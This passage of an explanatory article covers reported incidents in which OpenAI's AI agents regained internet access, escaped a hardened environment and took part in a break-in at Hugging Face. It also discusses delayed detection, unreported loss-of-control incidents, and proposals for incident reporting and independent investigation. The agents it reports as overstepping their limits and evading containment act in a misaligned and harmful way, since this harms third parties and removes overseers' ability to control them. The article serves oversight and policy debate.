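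If the complaint is accurate, detection had improved a great deal since July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice anything after its agents regained internet access. But containment had failed again, and two hours is four times the limit OpenAI had set for its most severe alerts, assuming this counted as one. The episode gives some support to both earlier readings, because better supervision made a large difference, as Recorded Future would expect, but a capable agent still got out of a hardened environment.

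OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal use of its models with tools, because the July incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

OpenAI rejects California's claim that it systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, the company argues that the lawsuit singles out one developer for a problem the whole industry shares. OpenAI has also started a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other groups can study its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or commercial reasons. If an outside group finds no problems under these terms, that is weaker evidence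 of safety than if the group could choose what to examine.

### Who has to report a near miss

California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public. These were not 80 successful attacks, and the two counts may use different definitions. If the counts are comparable, the public has heard about no more than a third of the incidents, and anyone estimating the risk by adding up near misses from public reports, as nuclear regulators do with theirs, would leave out most of them.

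Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the internal model that did most of the hacking was never put on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, was also involved, so regulators might argue that the duty applied to its part in the attack.

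In the United States, officials have mostly asked for information afterwards. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring developers to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

METR wants independent investigators to examine incidents with limited damage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants them to answer, including whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*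 proposed making investigations compulsory above a set severity and giving investigators the kind of access that US accident investigators have.

A reporting threshold based on severity would probably have missed the warnings in May and June, when nobody had reported any harm. American nuclear plants must report failures even when no harm follows, and a similar rule could apply whenever an AI agent crosses a boundary that was supposed to hold. That rule would have covered the internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.
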